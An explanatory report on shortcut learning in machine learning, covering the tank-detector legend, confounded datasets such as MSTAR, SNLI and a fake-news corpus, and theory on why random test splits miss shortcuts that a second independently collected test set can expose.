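# Testing models on independently collected data: why a second collection process exposes shortcuts that a random test split hides

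## Random test splits, second samples and the story of the tank detector

To estimate how well a machine learning model will do on new cases, developers usually collect one set of examples, set some aside at random, train the model on the rest and test it on those they set aside. Any quirk of the collection process (one camera, one hospital, one week of fine weather) is present in both parts, so a model that relies on the quirk can score well without having learned the task. Testing the model on data that other people collected, or that the same people collected in a different way, can reveal this.

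The usual illustration is a story about tanks, which Eliezer Yudkowsky told roughly like this in *Magical Categories* (2008), an essay on the difficulty of teaching goals to an AI. The US Army wanted a neural network (a model made of many simple connected units, whose connections change in strength during training) that could spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 200 photographs, 100 of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each set, and it correctly classified all the photographs they had kept back. The researchers handed it to the Pentagon, which soon returned it because it did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The tank photographs had all been taken on cloudy days and the photographs of empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to distinguish the weather rather than detect tanks.

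### A story without a source

The events in the tank story probably never happened. Yudkowsky admitted that he never found an original source. Gwern, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected tellings going back to the early 1990s and found no primary source behind any of them. Storytellers who cite anything cite a fairly recent work, typically one by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, and the story can't be traced further back from there. Jeff Kaufman, in *Detecting Tanks* (2015), noticed that Dreyfus published the story twice in 1992 in nearly the same words, calling it a "legend" in the article but not in the book.

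The versions also contradict each other. The tanks were photographed under cloudy skies in Yudkowsky's version and in sunshine in Dreyfus's. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, blamed a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. Other versions involve morning and afternoon shadows, or plywood tanks. One person remembers hearing a version about pigeons in 1984, and a 2002 university lecture described unmanned tanks in the 1991 Gulf War that shot at everything or at nothing.

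The tank story most likely began with a comment from the audience at a meeting. Edward Fredkin, who ran an imaging company in Los Angeles in the early 1960s, told Yudkowsky in a 2013 email that the story came from him. A comment under the forum post *machine learning and unintended consequences* reproduces the email. About fifty years earlier, Fredkin had heard a talk about a network that detected tanks in pictures. He stood up and said that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day, so the network might only be telling bright from dim. Nobody seems to have settled whether he was right. Gwern guesses that the talk was about a project by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, whose final reports the Army classified, which would explain why no correction ever appeared. If Gwern is right, the story is unfair to Kanal and Randall, because an early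 report from the project describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness from the images.

The danger is still real, as Gwern accepts, but Gwern thinks the story exaggerates it. Image models typically do worse on a new collection of photographs without becoming useless. A modern network would also struggle to rely on brightness alone, because developers standardise the brightness of their pictures, train on randomly lightened and darkened copies, and usually start from a network that has already learned edges and shapes from a million or so varied photographs. That seems fair, but brightening and darkening the pictures protects only against shortcuts based on brightness.

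Gwern also quotes an account of a real case, which happened to the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich. Student workers photographed insects of 54 classes in vials of alcohol, one box at a time, with a single class in each box. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and differed from day to day. The classifier performed surprisingly well, until a saliency map (a picture of which pixels influence the answer most) showed that it was relying on the bubbles and ignoring the insects.

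### The parts of the problem

Whether or not it is true, the tank story contains all the standard parts of the problem. The 100 photographs that the network learned from are the *training set*. The 100 that the researchers kept back from the same batch are the *original test set*, which should be chosen at random. Researchers also call such a set in-distribution, or i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed"), meaning that every example comes from the same source by the same procedure, and no example affects which others are included. The Pentagon's photographs are a *second test set*, meaning examples for the same task collected by a different process. A second test set is one kind of out-of-distribution, or o.o.d., test.

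The *collection process* is everything that determines which examples enter a data set, how they look and what labels they have. It includes the source, the collectors and their equipment, the selection rules, and the annotators who label the examples. In the tank story, it also includes the photographer's schedule, although nobody intended this.

A *cue* is any feature of an input that a model can use to predict the label. A gun barrel poking out of a bush is a cue, and so is a grey sky. The barrel is an *intended cue*, one people want the model to use. The sky predicts tanks only because of *confounding*, a link between a cue and the label created by the way the data was collected. Here the confounding is complete because every tank photograph has a grey sky and no other photograph does. A *shortcut* is a decision rule, such as "answer tank if the sky is grey", that works on the original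 test set but fails on data without the same confounding.

The *gap* is the score on the original test set minus the score on the second one. If half of the Pentagon's photographs showed tanks, guessing would score 50%, and the gap in the story would be 50 percentage points.

Medical studies often report a model's *AUC* (area under the curve) rather than its percentage of right answers. If one photograph with a tank and one without are picked at random, the AUC is the chance that the model gives the higher score to the one with the tank, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC does not depend on the threshold, the score above which a photograph is classified as having a tank. Suppose a network scores every photograph in a new set above the threshold. If half of them have tanks, its accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. But if the photographs with tanks still have the highest scores,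 its AUC is 1, and raising the threshold would correct the errors.

### Four groups of decision rules

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, worked out where shortcuts sit among all the things a model could learn. They treat a trained model as a decision rule, a function that assigns a label to every input, and they sort the possible rules into four groups, each inside the one before:

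all rules ⊃ rules that fit the training set ⊃ rules that also pass the original test ⊃ the intended rule

Their example is a network that has to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training images the stars always sit at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The original test images follow the same pattern.

Most rules fail even on the training set. For example, "answer star if there is a white pixel" fails because moons have white pixels too. Some rules fit the training set but fail on new images from the same source, which is called overfitting. In this toy world, at least three rules get both the training set and the original test set right. A model can go by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. All three rules get the same score on the original test, so we can't tell from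 that score which one a network has learned.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a standard three-layer network, with every unit connected to every unit in the next layer, and it learned to classify shapes by their location. On images that broke the link between location and shape, its accuracy fell to random guessing. The location rule is easy for this kind of network to learn because each pixel position has its own connections. It is harder to describe in words, since neither left versus right nor top versus bottom separates the two classes and the network has to combine them. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have taken this shortcut. So which shortcut a model takes depends on the model as well as on the data. Similarly, earlier work reviewed in *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) found that networks rely more on a simple accidental cue than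 on a more informative one if the informative one is harder to learn.

People decide that shape is the intended cue, and nothing in the training images indicates it. Someone who wanted to sort pictures by the object's position could use the same training set and would consider shape the accidental cue. A second test set exposes a shortcut only if it removes the accidental cue behind it. Stars and moons of random size would expose a model that counts white pixels, but if they stayed in their usual corners, a model that relies on location would still classify them all correctly.

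### Memorising is a different failure

Learning a shortcut is different from memorising, though the two are easy to confuse. Yudkowsky raises the possibility that the network had stored "100 special cases", one answer per training photograph. Such a network would have to guess on new photographs, and its chance of getting all 100 held-back photographs right would be 1 in 2<sup>100</sup>, or less than 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>. The perfect score on those photographs therefore all but rules out memorising, but it doesn't rule out the weather rule, because the held-back photographs have the same link between weather and tanks.

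Here is what each kind of learning would score if half of every set showed tanks and the weather in the second test set had nothing to do with them:

| What the network learned | Training set | Original test set | Second test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer to each training photograph, one by one | 100% | about 50% | about 50% |
| A grey sky means a tank | 100% | 100% | about 50% |
| What a tank looks like | 100% | 100% | 100% |

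People who tell the tank story sometimes confuse overfitting with shortcut learning. Gwern points out that in some versions the network already fails on extra photographs held back from the same batch, which would make it a story about overfitting. The two problems have different remedies. More photographs from the same few days would make memorising harder, but a rule based on the weather would still work just as well. Geirhos and colleagues make the general point that shortcuts rarely disappear when a data set gets bigger.

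However, a random split exposes memorising only if the examples are separate. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) uses images from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds pictures of the ground from radar echoes. Two radar images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical. A random split divides such pairs between the training and test sets, so a model that has memorised one image gets the other right.

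### Recognising vehicles with the vehicle removed

Shaya's paper also contains about the nearest thing to a real tank story. MSTAR, a 1990s set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle, two of them tanks, has been the standard benchmark in this field for more than 25 years, and networks now score about 99% on it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *ATRNet-STAR* that most of its public images come from a single location. All of it is flat grassland, but Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* that the height, density and moisture of the vegetation can change the radar echo. The ground differs from one type of vehicle to another, in the same way in the training and test images. The split is not random, since the radar looks down at 17 degrees in the training images and 15 degrees in the test images, but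 the ground is much the same in both. The details of the collection are not public, so outsiders can't say exactly why each type of vehicle has its own kind of ground.

Shaya blanked out the middle of each image, including the vehicle, and left only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames still identified the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. This shows that the ground contains a usable cue, but not that a network given the whole image uses it. Li and colleagues measured use more directly. They divided each network's score for the right answer among vehicle, shadow and ground using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that credits each part with what it adds, averaged over all combinations of the other parts. Across eight networks, the ground received between 27% and 50% of the credit.

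Liu and colleagues built ATRNet-STAR as a replacement, with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes. Its standard split is random, and on that split Shaya's network still reached 63.3% accuracy with the vehicle removed from the images, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Near-copies of the same patch of ground may account for some of this. Shaya then trained on two plain scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested on a factory, a town and woodland. Accuracy was 96.8% on held-back images from the training scenes and 22.8% on the new scenes.

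Blanking out the surroundings in both training and testing raised accuracy on the new scenes, so the ground had been misleading the network. But accuracy rose only to 30.8%, which left most of the gap, whereas in the tank story the background explains all of it. Some of the remaining gap may still be due to the ground, because the square that Shaya kept around each vehicle is 80 pixels wide and the typical vehicle fills only about 45 of them.

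## How a way of collecting data ties irrelevant cues to the right answer

The cause of the confounding in the MSTAR radar images is unknown, but researchers have traced confounding in many other data sets to a specific decision about where to get the examples or how to produce them.

Some misleading cues appear however carefully people collect the data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, distinguishes links that exist in the world from links that sampling adds. Waterbirds spend more time near water than landbirds do, so even a perfect sample of bird photographs would link the background to the label. If a photographer who signs pictures took all the waterbird pictures and none of the landbird pictures, the signature would also predict the label, but only in that data set.

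### Classes from different sources

The simplest way to create confounding is to collect each class from a different source. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited a widely used collection of real and fake news. All of the real articles came from the news agency Reuters, and all of the fake ones came from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Anything distinctive about Reuters articles, such as opening with the names of a city and the agency, therefore predicts that an article is real.

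The link can also be partial, since two sources may each contain both classes but in different proportions. About 46% of the articles in the news collection are fake after duplicates are removed. But among articles from the period that has both real and fake ones, only 11% of the latest fifth are fake. A model that recognised these late articles, perhaps from the events they mention, could call all of them real and be right 89% of the time. Models for diagnosing pneumonia have similarly relied on signs of which hospital an image came from.

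### Typical views and missing counterexamples

Photographers and search engines favour certain views. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, noticed that a Google image search for "mug" returned almost only mugs with the handle on the right. Photographers also tend to centre the object. Mirroring some of the images removes the bias towards right-hand handles but also reverses any text.

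Backgrounds are harder to fix. Nearly every photograph of a boat has water in it, so a classifier could label a picture "boat" whenever it detects water. Training discourages this shortcut only if the training set also contains plenty of rivers and lakes without boats. How well a background predicts the label therefore depends as much on the pictures without the object as on the pictures with it.

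Torralba and Efros measured how much the pictures without cars affect a car detector's score. They trained a detector on each of six data sets and tested it twice on cars from its own data set. The pictures without cars came from that same data set in one test and from all six in the other. Average precision, which is high when a detector ranks the real cars above everything else, was 16% to 20% lower with the mixed pictures for three of the six data sets. These detectors had learned to distinguish cars from the other things in their own data set, which was easier than distinguishing cars from things in general.

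### The habits of people who write examples

In *natural language inference*, a model decides whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, "contradiction" if it can't be, and "neutral" if it might be. To build the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has about 550,000 pairs, researchers showed paid online workers the caption of a photograph and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label.

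*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reports that a simple text classifier trained on the hypotheses alone, without the premises needed to judge them, chose the right label for 67.0% of the SNLI test pairs. Always choosing the most common label would score 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a later data set with premises from sources including fiction, letters and telephone calls, the classifier scored between 52% and 54%, against about 35% for the most common label.

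In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten data sets, using a neural network. On six of them, the network did better than always guessing the most common label. Its largest gain was on SNLI, where it reached 69.0% accuracy. It also gained 21 percentage points on a data set that a program had converted from linguists' annotations, so human writers are not the only source of these cues.

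The workers probably developed quick ways to write each type of hypothesis. Someone who is asleep isn't doing whatever the caption describes, so "sleeping" became a sign of contradiction. So did "nobody", "no" and "cat", the last probably because so many captions are about dogs. Neutral hypotheses often add a purpose or an adjective such as "tall" or "sad", and tend to be longer than the others. Entailed hypotheses replace a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal".

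Some of these recipes may come from the instructions. SNLI's guidelines give an example with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the entailed hypothesis "There are animals outdoors", and a neutral hypothesis in which puppies are running "to catch a stick". Both "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most strongly associated with entailment.

Each of these hypotheses can be correct. The problem, as Gururangan and colleagues point out, is how the wording is distributed across the labels, and deleting the easy pairs may only move the problem. If someone removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would remain mostly in the other two classes and become a cue for them. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the cues across the labels instead.

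A classifier that gets only the hypothesis has to use these cues, but a model that gets both sentences might not. Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into pairs that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three models given both sentences scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues, but the second group may also be harder for other reasons.

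In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this more directly. They took pairs that a hypothesis-only model had classified correctly and edited the premise so that a different label became right. Models trained on both sentences could change their predictions to match the edited premise, despite the strong cues in the hypothesis. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers more tasks and data sets and reports that models relied on cues in the partial input in some cases but not in others.

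The cues also depend on how the hypotheses were produced. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), a hypothesis-only model trained on one data set with human-written hypotheses still works on another. But a model trained on SNLI did no better than guessing on JOCI, whose hypotheses were generated by programs.

### Traces of a generating program

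Replacing the workers with a language model does not solve the problem. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave three 2023 models (GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B) nearly the same instructions as the SNLI workers. Classifiers trained only on the resulting hypotheses scored between 86% and 96%, compared with 72% for the same kind of classifier trained on the human-written hypotheses.

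The programs repeated themselves far more than people do. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in a training set of about 134,000 pairs, and over 90% of its hypotheses with the word "swimming" were contradictions. A simple classifier given only the ten most informative words got more than 60% right on each of the three machine-written data sets. Wrong labels had little to do with this, at least for GPT-4. When Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 of its pairs by hand, they agreed with 94% of the labels, slightly more than for SNLI.

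Programs that process images leave traces too. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, enlarged photographs with a program that fills in fine detail. A network learned to tell the enlarged versions from the originals with 95% accuracy, although both showed the same things. If a developer enlarged only the pictures of one class, perhaps because they were smaller, a network trained on them could use those traces to identify the class and ignore the objects.

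### Data sets that a model can recognise

Together, these habits leave traces in an input that reveal which data set, institution or program it came from. This report calls those traces a *source signature*. Torralba and Efros tested for such signatures with a game called Name That Dataset. They took 1,000 images from each of 12 popular data sets and trained a simple classifier to name the data set an image came from. It was right on 39% of new images, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

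Part of this is unsurprising, since some of the data sets focus on street scenes and others on single objects. So Torralba and Efros repeated the game with only cars, cropped from the images of five data sets. The classifier still got 61% right, against 20% for guessing. The cars also differed between data sets. Caltech-101 mostly showed them from the side, for example, and ImageNet had a lot of racing cars.

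They also tested whether a model trained on one data set works on another. When classifying whether an image contains a car, models had an average precision of 53.4 (out of 100) on images from the data set they were trained on and 27.5 on images from other data sets. The drop varied widely between training sets. A classifier trained on Caltech-101 fell from 96.9 to 26.7, whereas one trained on PASCAL VOC fell only from 35.2 to 32.6.

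Shortcuts account for only part of these losses. Data sets also differ in difficulty. On images of people, the classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC and ImageNet did better on the other data sets than on their own. Data sets can also define the same object differently. If one contains only racing cars seen from behind, no reasonable algorithm could learn from it that a family saloon seen from the side is a car.

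Collections have since grown from thousands of images to hundreds of millions, partly in the hope of making them more representative. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with three large collections: YFCC (photographs from Flickr), CC and DataComp (both captioned images from the web). They trained a modern network on a million images from each. It classified 84.7% of new images correctly by collection, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Accuracy was above 80% for 16 of the 20 possible combinations of three collections out of six.

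People are much worse at telling which collection an image came from. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could look through labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. As a control, Liu and He drew three sets at random from a single collection. A network could memorise the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones, so the high scores on separate collections reflect real differences between them.

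It is less clear what those differences are. Liu and He blurred the images, added noise and altered the colours, and accuracy stayed between 75% and 81%. They took this as evidence that the network uses more than fine traces in the pixels. Saleknia and Sabokrou disagree, because the collections differ in the original size of their images, and resizing every image to one standard size leaves traces of the original size that can survive blurring. When they gave trained networks meaningless textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp.

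They then grouped the real images by content, using features from a network trained without labels, and the groups matched the collections only 47% of the time. This probably understates the differences in content, because the grouping follows whatever divides the images most sharply, which need not be the difference between the collections. A simple classifier trained on the same features to identify the collection scored 67%, though some of that may also come from traces of resizing. The collections seem to differ in both content and resizing, and either difference can become a cue.

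### When a source signature does harm

Recognising the source of an image is harmless by itself. It becomes a shortcut only if the source predicts the label. Suppose a data set has equal numbers of articles from two publishers, and a model can tell the publishers apart perfectly but has learned nothing else:

| Fake articles from publisher A | Fake articles from publisher B | Accuracy of always giving the more common answer | Accuracy of going by publisher | Mutual information |
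|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 bits |
| 60% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 0.03 bits |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 1 bit |

If both publishers have the same share of fake articles, knowing the publisher adds nothing, however easy it is to recognise. The last column measures this. With *s* for the source signature and *y* for the label, mutual information is

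I(s; y) = H(y) − H(y | s)

where H(y) is the uncertainty about the label and H(y | s) is the uncertainty that remains once the source is known. Verma uses this quantity to say when a test score misleads: when I(s; y) is much higher in the data set than where people will use the model. The same condition applies to a network that can recognise a hospital from an X-ray, or the data set that a prompt came from.

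The large image collections in Liu and He's experiment have strong signatures, but the images have no labels that those signatures could predict. A developer who took all the cat pictures from YFCC and all the dog pictures from DataComp would link each collection's signature to a label. The car classifiers in Torralba and Efros's tests each learned from a single data set, so recognising the data set could not have helped them. Their losses on other data sets must come from differences in the images and labels themselves, such as typical views and definitions of a car.

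### What 99% accuracy measured in a fake-news corpus

In the ISOT or "Fake and Real News" corpus, which Verma audited, an article's source fully determines its label. The corpus contains 21,417 real articles and 23,481 fake ones. Studies of it routinely report accuracy above 98%, which is odd, because checking whether a story is true usually takes evidence from outside the text. Verma trained simple classifiers on the words and two-word phrases in the articles, and the best reached 99.1% on a random split.

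Verma then trained a classifier on the "subject" field alone, and it got a perfect F1 score of 1.000. (F1 combines the share of flagged articles that are fake with the share of fake articles that the classifier flags.) The real articles have one of two subject labels and the fake ones have one of six others, so the label always reveals whether an article is fake.

A careful researcher would drop the subject field and the name "Reuters", which appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. They would also remove duplicates, because when the data is split at random without removing them, about 19% of the test articles also appear word for word in the training set. But once the subject field was gone, removing "Reuters" and the duplicates lowered F1 only from 0.994 to 0.981.

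The real and fake articles still differ in style throughout the text. A classifier trained on just 543 articles, 2% of the usual number, had an F1 of 0.933. When Verma deleted the 1,000 most predictive words from the vocabulary, a classifier trained on the full set still scored 0.926. The strongest signs of a real article included "said" and the names of weekdays, which are typical of news agency reports. The strongest signs of a fake one included "video", "featured" and "getty", which come from how websites present pictures.

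Verma also split the corpus by subject, so the test articles had different subject labels from the training articles. The simple classifier's average precision (maximum 1) fell from 0.9995 on the random split to 0.948. DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, did better than the simple classifier on the random split but fell to 0.871 on the subject split. Splitting by date made almost no difference, presumably because publishers kept the same house style throughout.

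Finally, Verma trained the models on the whole corpus and tested them on LIAR, a set of political statements rated by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. The models' AUCs were between 0.54 and 0.57, and none was as accurate as calling every statement true. This comparison is a little harsh, as Verma acknowledges, because the statements in LIAR average 18 words and the training articles about 415. Some of the failure may therefore come from the change of format.

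Even so, the 99% score mainly measured how well a model can tell Reuters from other publishers and one set of topics from another. The models may also have learned something about truth, but no score on a random split could show that, because no publisher in the corpus has both real and fake articles.

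## Why a random split hides a shortcut and a second sample can show it

Another random split of the fake-news corpus would almost certainly give a score close to the original 99%. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) calls splitting the data the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. The mathematics behind it is sound, but it applies only to data gathered by the same collection process.

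### Two processes and two risks

Let A be the process that produced the training set and the original test set, and B the process that produced a second test set. The *risk* of a model f under a process is the chance that it gives the wrong label to an example from that process:

R<sub>A</sub>(f) = P<sub>A</sub>(f(x) ≠ y)

R<sub>B</sub>(f) = P<sub>B</sub>(f(x) ≠ y)

Here x is the input and y its correct label. Accuracy is one minus risk, so the true gap is R<sub>B</sub>(f) − R<sub>A</sub>(f).

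The score on the original test set is an estimate of accuracy under A, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits how far off it can be. For n independent examples from A and a model that nobody adjusts in response to the test,

P(|test accuracy − true accuracy under A| ≥ t) ≤ 2e<sup>−2nt²</sup>

With 10,000 examples, the right-hand side equals 0.05 when t is 0.0136. So with 95% confidence, the test score is within 1.4 percentage points of the true accuracy under A. This holds for any kind of model, which is why the check is so useful for neural networks. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* explains that people who train neural networks often do without guarantees in advance and rely on testing afterwards.

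But the inequality does not include R<sub>B</sub>. A million examples from A would shrink the margin to 0.14 points without adding any information about B. To apply the same reasoning to new collection processes, a developer would need a large random sample of processes. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, point out that researchers who train on several sources rarely have more than three or four, which is too few to represent all the others.

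### A worked example

Suppose two labels, tank and no tank, are equally common, and a model can use two cues. The shortcut cue, whether the sky is grey or blue, matches the right label 98% of the time under A and 50% under B. The intended cue, whether the shape of a tank is present, always matches the right label. Nothing else differs between A and B.

*Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) calls this kind of difference a *correlation shift*. The labels are as common under B as under A, and tanks under a blue sky look the same in both. Only the share of tanks that have a blue sky changes. Real collections usually differ in other ways too, but the correlation shift is what exposes a shortcut.

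The sky rule and the shape rule give different answers on 20 of 1,000 original test examples and on 500 of 1,000 examples from B. The shape rule is correct on every example in both sets, so the sky rule's accuracy drops from 98% to 50%.

A short formula covers every other model in this world. Let q be the share of examples on which the shortcut cue is right, *a* the model's accuracy on those, and *c* its accuracy on the rest, the conflicting examples. Then

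accuracy = q*a* + (1 − q)*c*

gap = (0.98 − 0.50)(*a* − *c*) = 0.48(*a* − *c*)

The gap is zero if the model does equally well on both kinds of example, and 48 points if it relies only on the sky. Yi and colleagues prove more generally that if a model's output doesn't depend on the shortcut cue once the label is fixed, its risk is the same under every process that differs only by a correlation shift.

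The formula also shows that the original score reveals little about how a model will do on B, because conflicting examples contribute at most 2 points to that score. A model that scores 98% might get every conflicting example wrong and everything else right, and would then score 50% on B. Or it might get every conflicting example right and make a few scattered mistakes elsewhere, and would then score 99% on B. A developer could easily attribute the missing 2% to wrong labels, since people who label data also make mistakes.

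### When the shortcut is the better rule

So far the shape rule has had a slightly better original score, so a developer comparing both rules would choose correctly. That changes if the intended cue is hard to read. Suppose the tanks are partly hidden, so that even a good reading of the shape is right only 85% of the time under both A and B, and that mistakes about shape are independent of the weather.

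The best way to combine two such cues is to add their *log-odds*. The log-odds of a cue is the natural logarithm of its chance of being right divided by its chance of being wrong:

sky under A: ln(0.98 / 0.02) = 3.89

shape: ln(0.85 / 0.15) = 1.73

When the two cues conflict, the most accurate classifier possible under A follows the cue with the larger log-odds, which is always the sky. Under B, the log-odds of the sky are ln(0.50 / 0.50) = 0, so the best classifier follows the shape.

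| Rule | Original test, shape always right | Second test, shape always right | Original test, shape right 85% of the time | Second test, shape right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the sky | 98% | 50% | 98% | 50% |
| Follow the shape | 100% | 100% | 85% | 85% |

In this version the original test ranks the rules in the wrong order. Of 1,000 original examples, the cues conflict on 164, and the sky cue is right on 147 of them. A larger original test set would only make the wrong ranking more certain. Of 1,000 examples from B, the cues conflict on 500, and the shape cue is right on 425 of them.

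Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) use the same addition in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* to describe language models that take shortcuts. For example, a model that guesses a person's occupation from a biography may rely on the person's gender. If the model has learned the training distribution perfectly, and the relevant content and the shortcut cue are independent once the label is fixed, its log-odds are the sum of a part that depends on the content and a part that depends only on the cue.

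A model that follows the shortcut may still have learned the intended cue. In the tank example, the best classifier under A is more confident when the shape agrees with the sky than when it doesn't. Its accuracy on B is 50%, the same as guessing, but its AUC there is 0.675 because its scores still carry some information about shape. Scores based on shape alone would have an AUC of 0.85. Matton and colleagues recover the lost ranking by having a second language model rewrite each text with every possible value of the shortcut cue, then averaging the original model's predictions across the rewrites. This requires knowing what the shortcut is.

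If the confounding is complete and the intended cue is always right, no original example separates the two rules, as with the stars and moons. A better training method can't fix this, because the training data fits the task "find the grey skies" just as well as "find the tanks". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes the general point that a method using only data from the first source can't guarantee a low error on both of two such tasks. Under B, the tasks have opposite answers for half of the pictures, so any answer the model gives for those pictures is wrong for one of the tasks. Its two error rates must therefore add up to at least 50%, so at least one must be 25% or more.

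### The picture in two dimensions

The same argument is easier to see on a graph. The horizontal axis shows the intended cue, shape, with "looks like a tank" at +1 and "doesn't" at −1. The vertical axis shows the shortcut cue, with a grey sky at +1 and a blue sky at −1. Every picture is at one of the four corners. If shape always identifies tanks correctly, tanks are on the right and empty woods are on the left.

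Nearly all the data from A is in two opposite corners, the top right (tanks under grey skies) and the bottom left (empty woods under blue skies). A model that draws a straight line between the classes could separate these corners in many ways. A vertical line separates them by shape, a horizontal line separates them by sky, and many slanted lines in between also work. Data from B fills all four corners equally. The bottom right corner contains tanks under blue skies, which the vertical line classifies as tanks and the horizontal line classifies as empty woods.

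The straight lines through the centre that classify the two main corners correctly cover a range of 180 degrees. Half of them, those within 45 degrees of vertical, also classify the other two corners correctly and score 100% on B, while the rest misclassify those corners and score 50%. If the original test set has no examples at the other two corners, every line in the range scores 100% on it.

### Why training finds the shortcut when the intended cue is enough

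If shape is always right and A includes a few conflicting examples, only the lines near vertical fit all the data. Training often still fails to find the intended rule, even though these data seem sufficient. Nagarajan and colleagues asked why this happens even when the intended cue is perfectly reliable, simple to use and more accurate than the shortcut.

Nagarajan and colleagues began with the four corners and a *max-margin classifier*, which draws its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. As long as each corner contains at least one example, the best boundary is exactly vertical. The classifier ignores the sky even if only one example in a thousand conflicts, because the boundary depends on the examples' positions, not their number. The four corners therefore can't explain what happens with real pictures. The researchers found two explanations, which they call skews.

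The *geometric skew* arises because real examples of one class vary, with some tanks obvious and others nearly hidden. As the number of examples grows, a linear classifier (one that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results) needs larger weights to separate every example by at least a fixed margin. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this growth in weights for handwritten digits from the MNIST data set and small photographs from CIFAR-10. They suspect, but did not prove, that larger samples bring in rarer and harder cases.

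A classifier can fit the training set in two ways. It can separate all the pictures by shape, which requires large weights. Or it can use the sky for most pictures and learn just enough about shape to classify the few where the sky would give the wrong label, which requires much smaller weights. A max-margin classifier by definition has the smallest weights that achieve the margin, so it fits the training set the second way.

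Nagarajan and colleagues turned this into a theorem about linear classifiers. Let r be the size of the weights needed to separate only the conflicting examples by the intended cue, divided by the size needed to separate all examples that way. If the shortcut cue takes the values +1 and −1, its weight w satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

When conflicting examples are rare, r is small and w must be close to 1 or larger. Reversing the shortcut cue changes the classifier's output by 2w. Once r is below 1/16, this change is more than 1, which is enough to misclassify an example that only just has the required margin of 1. As conflicting examples become more common, r approaches 1 and w has to approach 0.

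The *statistical skew* comes from how training proceeds. Gradient descent changes the weights in many small steps, each lowering the average error. At the start, all examples count about equally, so each cue gains weight in proportion to how often it is right minus how often it is wrong. In the example with perfect shapes, the shape gains 1 unit and the sky gains 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, so after one step the model relies on both almost equally. It still classifies the corners where shape and sky conflict correctly, but with a margin of 0.04 compared with 1.96 for the others, so a slightly greyer sky would be enough to cause a mistake.

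Later steps reduce the model's reliance on the sky, but extremely slowly. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers without a geometric skew, the influence of the shortcut relative to the intended cue shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. Halving it requires squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million. The upper limit on that influence is also proportional to the same log-odds as before, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is how often the shortcut is right. For the sky under A, the log-odds are 3.89.

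To test the statistical skew on its own in neural networks, they made two copies of each training image, one with an added cue that agreed with the label and one with a cue that disagreed. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the disagreeing ones by ten to one. Duplicating an example doesn't change its position, so there was still no geometric skew. Even so, networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the added cue, for both digits and photographs.

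These theorems apply to linear models in deliberately simple settings, and Nagarajan and colleagues stress that no single mechanism explains every failure. In one of their experiments, most photographs of cats and dogs had a bluish tint and a minority had a greenish one, with no link between tint and animal. The network's accuracy still fell by at least 20% when every test photograph was greenish. They traced the drop to a less visible correlation, in which the difference between two colour channels was linked to the label. Checking whether tint correlated with the label would not have revealed this link.

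### Equal scores from different models

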